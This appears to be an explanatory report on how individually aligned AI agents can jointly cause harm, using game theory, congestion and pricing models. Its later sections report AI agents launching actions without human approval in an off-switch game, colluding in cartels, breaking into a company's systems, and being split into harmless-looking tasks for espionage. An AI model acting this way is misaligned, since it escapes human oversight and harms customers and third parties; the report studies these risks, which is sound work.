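# Evaluating harms from interacting populations of individually aligned AI agents

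## Harm that arises between agents: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents already handle customer-service requests, arrange meetings, buy goods and book reservations (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, 2026). Most research on their safety is about whether one agent does what its principal wants. A smaller body of research is about what happens when many agents with different principals meet in the same market, network or dispute. Even when each agent does its job faithfully, together they can raise prices, slow down a shared service, make a dispute worse or put some people in a market at a disadvantage. The concepts for describing such harm come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The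 methods for measuring it come from the testing of AI models.

### Agents, principals and populations

Unlike ordinary automation, an AI agent decides what to do as it goes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts on it, often towards a given goal, without following a set plan. The agents in the paper combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, with software that gives it tools and a memory. These agents can handle more varied situations than a script can, but they are harder to predict.

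Principals rarely approve each step an agent takes. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that decisions can come too fast and too often for that, so people oversee the policy instead, giving a general instruction and leaving the agent to work out the rest. An agent is individually aligned if it faithfully pursues what its own principal wants, within the limits that principal accepts. An agent can meet this narrow definition without any concern for outsiders, such as other people's customers or neighbours.

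A population is the set of agents that interact in one setting, together with their models, instructions and principals. So a thousand copies of one model told to "get me the lowest price" are a different population from the same thousand copies told to "get me a fair price".

Many of the multi-agent systems firms now build are teams, where one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues consider only such teams, and *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares them with single agents on 12 tasks. Findings about teams only partly apply to populations with separate principals, because nobody can reconfigure a market the way a firm can reconfigure its whole team.

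### Two booking assistants

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mentions in passing that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, letting its user pick one later and cancel the rest. A smaller, made-up version of this example is enough to explain the game theory.

Ana and Ben live in a town with few restaurants, and each asks an assistant to arrange dinner on Friday. Either assistant can hold one reservation, or hold two and cancel the spare at the last minute. The spare gives its user a choice on the night, but it also takes a table that the other user might have wanted. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Here are the payoffs, Ana's first:

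| | Ben's assistant holds one | Ben's assistant holds two |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant holds one** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana's assistant holds two** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's assistant holds one table, a spare raises Ana's score from 3 to 4. If Ben's assistant holds two, a spare raises her score from 0 to 1. Ana gains one point from the spare either way, so an assistant that serves her well holds two tables. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both assistants hold two, and both users end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

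That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no party gains by changing only its own. (A strategy is a rule for what to do in each possible situation.) If Ana's assistant dropped its spare while Ben's kept both, Ana would fall from 1 point to 0. The better outcome, 3 each, is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain a point by adding a spare. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than joint restraint would. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and anyone who read either one's records would find competent service.

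Two assistants that run on the same model might be able to avoid this problem. Each might reason that the other will choose as it does, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and therefore hold one. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is sound, and there is much less basis for it in a population of mixed models.

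Repetition offers a more ordinary way out, because parties who meet again can react to what happened before. Suppose that after each Friday there is a probability δ that Ana and Ben will want the same tables the next week. Each assistant holds one table as long as the other has always done so, and holds two for ever after the first breach. If both keep to this rule, each user can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1−δ). An assistant that breaks it gets its user 4 once and 1 in every later week, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good for the user whenever δ is 1/3 or more, so a fairly modest chance of meeting again can support restraint between two entirely self-interested parties.

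It doesn't guarantee restraint, because holding two tables every week is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. If both sides know which Friday is the last, the threat of later punishment has no force that night, and then none the Friday before, and cooperation can unravel back to the start. The rule also requires each assistant to see what the other did. In the games that Willis and colleagues use, players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot tell who didn't.

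Larger groups also make the problem worse. In one of those games, the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributed units double, and all n players share the proceeds equally. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player therefore has less reason to contribute as the group grows, even though everyone would still end up with 2 units if all contributed and only 1 if nobody did.

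### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by how closely the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. When placed on the same road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Because the training largely builds in the conflict, the experiment shows how miscoordination can happen but not how often it would. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to diminish as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about the other two classes of failure, which more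 capable agents may make worse.

Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This includes much more than fighting. Ana and Ben's outcome of 1 each counts as conflict because 3 each would be better for both. Since people's interests are rarely identical or wholly opposed, agents that serve them well will mostly meet agents whose goals partly differ from their own.

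Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard case is a group of sellers who together keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Under this scheme, collusion includes sellers' agents keeping prices above the competitive level and agreements to divide up a market. Conflict includes overuse of a shared resource. It also includes escalation, in which each party answers the other's move with a more damaging one, and races, in which each gives up a safeguard so as not to fall behind. Markets that become unfair or unstable without collusion don't fit the scheme well. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, US share prices collapsed and trading algorithms made the fall worse. Hammond and colleagues don't assign that crash to any of the three categories, though they class an agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark under conflict.

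The categories overlap in other places too. Two sellers who would each like to undercut the other are also in a social dilemma, and they show joint restraint by keeping prices high. This has the same structure as Ana and Ben behaving well. It counts as collusion because customers pay the higher price and because we judge that sellers ought to compete. Agents with a common principal can also have different goals. Reid and colleagues count mixed motives among the failures that occur inside a single organisation, where agents with separate objectives can each act sensibly and still produce a poor result for the whole.

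Alongside the three classes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, conditions under which any of the failures can occur. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something the others don't. For example, the seller of a used car knows its true condition, but the buyer has no reason to believe the seller, so a deal that would suit both falls through. Network effects depend on how agents connect. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Selection pressures from training and from the choices of developers and users determine which kinds of agent spread. If ruthless agents earn more, people will copy them. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops and similar patterns among agents that adapt to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing bots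 on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.

Commitment and trust can prevent harm or enable it, because an agent that cannot bind itself to a promise loses worthwhile deals, but the ability to bind itself also lets an agent make credible threats. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues describe this part as speculative, and it is the only factor for which they give no case study. Multi-agent security concerns attacks that exploit the presence of several agents. In one experiment they cite, single models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, while a strong, well-guarded model and a weaker, unguarded one together produced it 43% of the time.

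General catalogues of AI risk mostly leave out harm that arises between agents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and found multi-agent risks in 7% of them.

### Testing one agent and testing a population

Reid and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "evaluation". In risk management, it means deciding whether a known risk is acceptable. Among AI researchers, it means a technical test of what a system can do or tends to do, which is the meaning that matters for agents.

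A single-agent evaluation scores one agent in an environment with no other independent AI agents. For Ana's assistant, testers might build an imitation booking site, enter her request and check whether she gets a table she likes. An assistant that holds a spare booking will do at least as well on this test as one that doesn't. Adding scripted waiters and a simulated Ana would make the test more realistic, but it would still be a single-agent test. The result of 1 each appears only in a multi-agent evaluation, which puts several distinct agents together and scores the joint outcome. Developers seldom run this kind of evaluation.

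*EAIR* (2026), a study of agents inside companies, gives an even clearer example. A support agent and a customer-retention agent each issue a payment that the rules allow, but together the payments exceed the company's cap. Checking either agent alone will not reveal the problem.

Testers also have to choose which population to test, and the choice can change the result. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, under instructions to favour either their own interest or the group's, and ran the strategies against each other in groups of 4 to 256. In a game about a shared, regrowing resource, strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64 they achieved only about half of the possible welfare, even when every strategy had been written to favour the group, so a tester who tried only groups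 of four would have passed the model. The strategies were fixed programs with two possible moves per round, very different from live agents on the open internet, and Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that single-agent evaluations cannot predict the dynamics that arise among several agents. That seems too strong as a general claim. Anyone who has the payoff table for Ana and Ben, and knows that each assistant will take a spare when it can, can predict the joint outcome without running the two together. Willis and colleagues do something close to this when they record how each strategy responds to all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game. Such a prediction requires a record of how the agent responds to others and a correct account of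 what the combined actions lead to. Both can be obtained for a small game, but there is no such list of histories for an agent that negotiates in plain language with strangers.

### The baseline, and whose losses count

A collective harm is a loss to principals or outsiders that arises from the agents' interaction, measured against a stated baseline. If Ana's assistant books the wrong evening, her loss is not a collective harm, because it would have happened with no other agent in town. When both assistants hold spare bookings, the resulting loss does arise from their interaction, and its size depends on the baseline used.

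There are several ways to judge an outcome, and they disagree. Willis and colleagues add up all players' payoffs and place the total on a scale from 0, the worst total the game allows, to 1, the best. For Ana and Ben, the totals run from 2 to 6. The outcome scores 1 if both hold one, 0 if both hold two, and 0.5 if one user gets 4 and the other gets nothing. This last outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, since any change that helps the loser takes something from the winner, so it is not a conflict under the definition of Hammond and colleagues. The total also doesn't measure how payoffs are distributed, and adding payoffs makes sense only if one point means the same to Ana as to Ben.

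Both yardsticks measure the distance from an ideal. To find out whether the agents made things worse, one needs to know what would have happened without them. If people in this town used to telephone for tables and seldom made a second call, the assistants have left each user 2 points worse off. If everyone was already double-booking by hand, the baseline is 1 point each and the assistants have made no one worse off, however bad the situation looks. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the first case could arise if advances in AI help people get past the technical, legal or social barriers that normally keep selfish behaviour in check.

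In the booking game the Nash equilibrium is the harmful outcome, whereas in pricing the usual reference point is the Nash equilibrium of a game played once, and the harm is that sellers do better than that. A tester who applied the booking game's scoring rule to pricing, and counted only the principals' payoffs, would give colluding sellers the highest scores for cooperation.

This is why a test has to fix in advance whose losses it counts. A test that counts only principals would rate a cartel a success, and Ana and Ben's wasted Friday would be left out if only outsiders counted. Counting both is the natural choice, but it requires figures for people who have no agent in the game and whom the designers may not have thought of. The payoff table above has this defect because it leaves out the restaurants, which lose a table's takings each time an assistant cancels a spare booking too late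 for anyone else to take it.

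## What individual alignment guarantees about a group, and what it does not

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Ana's and Ben's booking assistants count as individually aligned because each did what its own user wanted. Many people would expect more from an aligned AI system. Researchers use "aligned" in at least three senses, and a claim about groups can be true in one sense and false in another.

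A *faithful* agent is simply an individually aligned one, such as Ana's assistant when it holds a spare table for her.

A *decent* agent serves its principal but also follows the law and ordinary ethics, even when the principal would be happy for it not to. It won't lie to the restaurant, but it might hold a spare table, since many considerate people do.

An *impartial* agent gives everyone's interests the same weight as its principal's. It would drop the spare booking whenever someone else needed the table more, and Ana might then switch to an assistant that would keep it.

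*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and, more broadly, of the people who interact with the systems or are affected by them. This definition covers all three meanings. The paper then argues that when AI agents divide up a market, each is faithfully pursuing its assigned goal and none is individually misaligned. That is right if "aligned" means faithful, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's broad definition, because customers who overpay are among the people affected.

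### The argument and its premises

The argument that aligned agents can add up to a bad group goes like this:

1. Each agent is faithful to its principal.
2. The principals' interests conflict, or their acts impose costs on others.
3. Nothing in faithfulness makes an agent count those costs.
4. So the joint outcome can be bad, even though no agent has failed its principal.

The first premise is a simplifying assumption. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists four parties who may each have a claim on the same agent: its developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its end user. A shop's assistant that steers a customer towards the more expensive brand is faithful to the shop but not to the customer. Having several principals might help the group, though. A developer has a say over every copy of its model, so it could forbid all of them from holding spare tables. But if rival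 developers' assistants kept holding spares, its own users would lose out, so the developers face a social dilemma of their own.

The second premise describes most real populations, but conflict is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad outcome. The simulated drivers trained on American and Indian conventions shared the goal of clearing a path for the ambulance, but they still blocked it. Competing sellers have sharply opposed interests, and their competition benefits customers.

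The third premise is true of faithfulness alone, but a faithful agent may well count costs to others for some other reason. If Ana hates wasting a restaurant's table, her assistant has to take that into account. If the restaurant charges £20 for a late cancellation, the assistant has to consider the £20. A faithful agent's behaviour therefore also depends on what its principal cares about and on the rules of the setting. People who can change those rules may be able to prevent the harm without changing the agents.

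The conclusion says only that the outcome *can* be bad. To find out how bad, one needs a particular case.

### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which two roads run from a suburb to a railway station. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers on it and an hour with all of them. Suppose every driver has a navigation agent whose only job is to get that driver to the station as fast as possible.

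The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it is quicker if anybody at all stays off it. Every agent therefore chooses the narrow road, and everyone takes an hour. If a share x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half of the drivers then take an hour, as before, and the other half take 30 minutes. Under the agents' choices, the average trip takes 1/(3/4), or 4/3, times as long as under the best split. No agent has misbehaved, and a driver whose agent deliberately chose the wide road would have grounds for complaint.

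Drivers could take turns on the wide road, which would give each of them an average trip of 45 minutes. But an agent could save its driver half an hour by quietly taking the narrow road when it was that driver's turn on the wide one. The drivers would need some way to make one another's agents follow the rota.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that self-interested choices add nothing to the total cost, and Pigou's roads have a value of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that 4/3 is also the highest possible value for a road network of any size or layout, if travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of total traffic.

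That fairly reassuring result does not hold for roads that clog suddenly. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it flows freely until nearly everyone is on it. The agents all still choose it, and everyone still takes an hour. The best split would put about 79% of agents on the narrow road, and the average journey would take 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is now about 3.5, and steeper curves raise it without limit. The agents are the same in both versions, so testing the agents alone could not show which of these losses to expect.

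An extra option can make everyone worse off. In an example of Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes, each with one wide stretch and one narrow stretch. They split evenly, and every trip takes 90 minutes. Then a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both narrow stretches. They all do, and every trip now takes two hours.

A toll can fix Pigou's problem. Roughgarden and Tardos, building on older work, explain that drivers who each choose selfishly will reach the best split if each is also charged for the delay they cause others. On the original narrow road, that delay comes to x hours. Added to the driver's own x hours, it makes 2x, which equals the hour on the wide road when x is 1/2. A toll that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's delay would therefore get the same faithful agents to divide evenly between the roads.

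People who choose their own routes face the same incentives, so this doesn't show that AI navigation makes traffic worse. The agents would have caused the 15-minute delay only if drivers spread out across the roads before using them, perhaps from habit or because they didn't know which road was faster.

### Control and cooperation

Pigou's agents serve their drivers perfectly and still do badly together. In practice, agents may also serve their principals badly, and it helps to keep the two problems apart. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, do this with a model in which each principal has one agent and leaves every action to it. A *delegation game* consists of the agents' possible strategies and two payoffs for each pair in every outcome, one for the agent and one for its principal. Control is about whether an agent acts as its own principal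 would like. Cooperation is about whether the agents do well together. Either can fail because preferences differ or because the agents aren't competent enough, which gives four things to measure:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely does the agent's ranking of outcomes match its principal's? | How close does the agent come to its best available response? |
| **Cooperation** | How close are the agents' preferences to those of someone who wants the best total for all of them? | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome do the agents close? |

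Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four can vary while the other three stay fixed, so we can't infer anything about cooperation from perfect control. They also prove that the principals can lose almost everything there is to lose even with perfect control and only one Nash equilibrium. In one such game, two agents can each hold back or grab. If both hold back, each principal gets 0.99, and if both grab, each gets 0.01. If only one grabs, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, grabbing gets an agent's principal 0.01 more, so two faithful and competent agents both grab.

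Sourbut and colleagues measure such a loss against the distance between two imaginary extremes, one where every principal gets his or her favourite outcome and one where every principal gets the worst. On that scale the grabbing game loses 98%, while Ana and Ben lose 50%. They also derive an upper limit on the loss. It is complicated in general, but if each agent's payoffs are the same as its principal's and each agent responds as well as it can, it comes down to

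loss ≤ (1 − C) × (best average payoff − average payoff in the worst equilibrium),

where C is the agents' collective capability, from 0 to 1. For Ana and Ben this is 2(1 − C). With perfect control, everything depends on how much there is to lose and how well the agents cooperate.

Similar preferences aren't enough either. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which, as the number of possible actions grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical and the loss still approaches its maximum. Even perfect control combined with perfect cooperation might not produce the highest total welfare for the principals, because alignment in this model preserves the order of a principal's preferences but not their strength. Suppose Ana would slightly prefer the window table and Ben needs it for his wheelchair. Their agents could reach a bargain that neither principal can improve on without hurting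 the other, but that still gives Ana's slight preference as much weight as Ben's need.

Testers can't tell how well agents would cooperate from watching them act alone, or how each would do alone from watching them together. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found it much easier to estimate alignment than capability from limited data. But they assumed an observer who sees the payoffs of both the agents and the principals, which few real observers do.

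### Agents that act differently in company

So far, the agents have behaved no worse in a group than they would alone. But an agent that behaves well alone could behave badly in a group. In that case, passing a single-agent test may not reliably predict even that one agent's behavior.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this can happen to *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. The paper starts from an earlier model in which a single agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The human knows whether the action is a good idea but sometimes makes the wrong choice. An agent that isn't sure does better to wait, because the human will usually stop a bad action. A very confident agent has little to gain from waiting and risks a human error. If the agent's belief about the action's value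 follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it is willing to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human is.

In their example, a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times what the first would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other one to lose 0.48. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait if it were the only one. Together they face these payoffs, with agent 1's first and each worked out from that agent's own beliefs:

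| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting for approval, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching without it (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. Each agent launches without approval because, if it waited, the manager could run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects to lose money.

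Both agents are trying to maximize the firm's profit and disagree only about which campaign will do that. So agents can escape human control together without any conflict between principals.

The result depends less than it seems to on the thin margins in the table and on 0.48 being so close to the threshold of 0.5. If agent 2 is going to launch, agent 1's decision changes the firm's profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, and the threshold for waiting is now only 0.16. The same calculation for both agents shows that launching together is an equilibrium whenever each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's. Below 0.48, it may not be the only equilibrium.

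Corrigibility does carry over to the group, for any number of agents, if the campaigns' profits simply add up. Agrawal and colleagues regard that as a special case and report failures under many other ways of combining profits. The agents in their model choose at the same moment, can't talk and have fixed beliefs. The proof shows that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but it doesn't show how often real ones would.

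There is also experimental evidence that a group of agents can act less ethically than a single agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, using the same twelve tasks. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client on a business problem that had led a real company into trouble with a US federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow its profits, which Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender that could win more views by promoting false stories, and a treatment policy for hospital patients that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

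Another model scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also preferred the single agents' proposals, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

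The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the overall task. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

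It is uncertain how far this generalises. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the team's ethics penalty on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly even on its own. They chose tasks where profit and ethics conflict, and every team worked for a single firm. The models all date from 2025. Still, the experiment is good evidence that even if a model behaves ethically on its own, a team built from it may not.

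### Would a well-aligned agent refuse?

A critic might reply that the argument depends on a very thin idea of alignment, and that nobody should want an agent that is merely faithful. If a sales manager with orders to raise profits rings a competitor to fix prices, we blame the manager rather than the incentives, because a decent person would not have made the call. A decent agent would likewise refuse to join a cartel or sabotage a colleague. If it goes along, the fault lies in the agent, and testers can find it without a population by posing as a rival, offering to fix prices and seeing what the agent does.

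Some evidence supports the critic. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude agents formed cartels in a simulated vending business, and that Anthropic attributed this to particular parts of their training. When Anthropic left those parts out for a later model, the behaviour disappeared. The gap between teams and single agents also shrank with Opus 4.5, which suggests that better agents can form better groups.

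I don't think the same answer can cover every kind of harm, though, because in some of them nobody does anything wrong.

Congestion is the clearest case. Taking the faster road is lawful and ordinary, so a decent agent has no reason to refuse, and it would rightly pass a single-agent test of how well it serves its driver. The objection therefore fails here. Even impartial agents might not solve the problem. If everyone is on the narrow road, an impartial agent would notice that its driver adds two hours to the group's total travel time there, including one hour of delay to others, but would add only one hour on the wide road, so it would switch. But if all the agents reason this way from the same traffic map, they all switch and leave the narrow road empty. They would need some way to split up between the roads, even if each agent just tossed a coin.

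Price matching is harder to judge. Suppose two shops buy an item for £6 and each sell it for £10 to 50 customers, so each shop earns £200. If one cut its price to £9 and won all 100 customers, it would earn £300. But if the other shop's agent matches the cut before any customers move, the first shop keeps its 50 customers and earns only £150. Neither shop has a reason to cut, and customers go on paying £10. If the law allows this as long as each shop decides on its own, a decent agent would have little reason to refuse to match prices, since most people see matching a rival's price as ordinary competition, but an impartial agent would refuse because customers end up paying more.

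So the objection holds for price matching only if we expect agents to be impartial, or if lawmakers or developers forbid the practice. A single-agent test could easily detect that an agent matches prices, but it couldn't show that this does harm, because that depends on the other shop. If only one of the two shops matches prices, that shop can still undercut the other, and prices may well fall.

The critic is mostly right about cartels and sabotage. An agent that takes part in either is not decent, whatever its rivals are doing. A test with a scripted rival or colleague should catch many such agents, and developers should run one. But a fault in one agent may be easier to find in a group. The vending simulation that exposed the cartels had several agents competing. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them reasoned that it should carry on because its peers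 were doing it. Anderson cautions that those agents had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. He thinks a single-agent test might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but it couldn't show how a large group would develop or what it could do.

An agent must also recognise the wrong it is taking part in before it can refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by having it break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. Testing any one of those agents on its own task would have shown it doing ordinary work.

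## Collusion through prices alone

The two shops in the price-matching example kept their price at £10 without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sellers sustain supracompetitive prices without an agreement, because each expects the others to react if it cuts its price. A supracompetitive price is one above the Nash equilibrium price of a one-period pricing game.

### High prices, parallel prices and cartels

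Many high prices have causes other than collusion. An airport café may charge a lot because its rent is high or because it has no competitor. A seller that has never tried a lower price may be overcharging by mistake. Even sellers that compete fully will charge more than cost if some customers prefer one brand to another.

Similar prices are weak evidence of collusion. Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may both be reacting to the cost of oil. Explicit collusion, in which the members of a cartel communicate and agree on prices or on who gets which customers, is generally illegal. Competition law in the United States and the European Union is aimed mainly at such agreements, so sellers that watch each other's public prices and decide for themselves usually break no law, even if they end up colluding tacitly.

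Identifying tacit collusion requires knowing how rivals would react to a price cut, which is hard to observe because nobody cuts prices if the threat of retaliation works. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a looser definition that counts any supracompetitive outcome as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms reach it without being designed to. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning and write about "price regimes". The label doesn't change what customers pay, but knowing the cause of a high price helps predict how long the harm will last. A price sustained by a threat should fall once sellers can no longer see each other's cuts, while one caused by a mistake should fall when somebody notices the mistake.

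### A market small enough to calculate

Most of the experiments use an imaginary market from a study of pricing algorithms by Calvano and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each of n sellers offers its own version of a product, and each customer buys one version or nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)].

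Here pᵢ is the seller's price, a is how much customers like the product, a₀ is how much they like keeping their money, and μ is how different the versions seem to them. If μ is tiny, a slightly cheaper seller gets nearly all the customers. Each seller's profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of one unit.

The usual settings are two sellers, a = 2, a₀ = 0, c = 1 and μ = 0.25. A seller that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit where p − c = μ/(1 − q). When both sellers do this, they each charge about 1.473, serve 47% of customers and earn 0.223. This is the Nash equilibrium, and its price is 47% above cost even without collusion. A monopolist that owned both versions would charge more, because it keeps a customer who switches from one version to the other. It would maximize its profit where p − c = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of about 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 on each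 version.

The profit-gain index places sellers' profits between these two benchmarks:

index = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

It is 0 if sellers earn what they would in the Nash equilibrium and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. The table also gives customers' surplus, which is how much more their purchases are worth to them than they pay.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Profit-gain index | Customers' surplus |
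|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.508 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 2.25 | 0.265 | 0.37 | 0.138 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it gives sellers 71% of the possible gain. Profit rises quickly at first and then levels off near the monopoly price, so sellers can get most of the benefit without colluding perfectly. Above the monopoly price, the index becomes misleading. It is lower at 2.25 than at 1.70, even though customers are far worse off at 2.25. Measuring harm to customers therefore requires looking at prices as well as profits.

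### How patient the sellers must be

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can raise its profit from 0.3375 to 0.4117 for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66, the most profitable cut. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price forever, both sellers earn 0.2229 per period from then on.

Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Holding the price is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) and cutting it is worth 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

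δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

The same calculation gave Ana's and Ben's booking assistants a threshold of 1/3, but here the cooperation hurts outsiders. A firm that changes its prices daily and cares at all about next month is far above the 0.39 threshold.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about such thresholds in a similar model. The arrangement breaks if either seller is too impatient, and sellers need more patience if a rival might miss a price cut. In the market above, the threshold rises from 0.39 to about 0.56 if a rival notices a cut only half the time.

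As in the booking game, passing the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Patient sellers could settle at many prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, so researchers run experiments to see which prices actual agents reach.

### From trial and error to language models

Calvano and colleagues used a simple algorithm called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last period's prices, s, and the price p that it might charge next. The entry Q(s, p) is an estimate of long-run profit. After charging p, earning π and arriving at a new pair of prices s′, the agent updates the entry:

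Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)],

where α sets how quickly new experience replaces old and the maximum is over all the prices p′ it could charge next. Usually the agent picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random, and it does so less and less as time goes on.

Nothing in this procedure refers to rivals or collusion, but Fish and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues both describe pairs of these agents learning to charge prices above the competitive level. The agents also learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several periods, so something like a threat seemed to keep prices high.

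It was unclear whether this could happen in a real market, because the agents need very long training and a competitor can exploit them. Calvano and colleagues counted a pair as settled only when neither agent's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, which would take 274 years at one price a day. Later studies cited by Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome depended on details such as how the agents explore.

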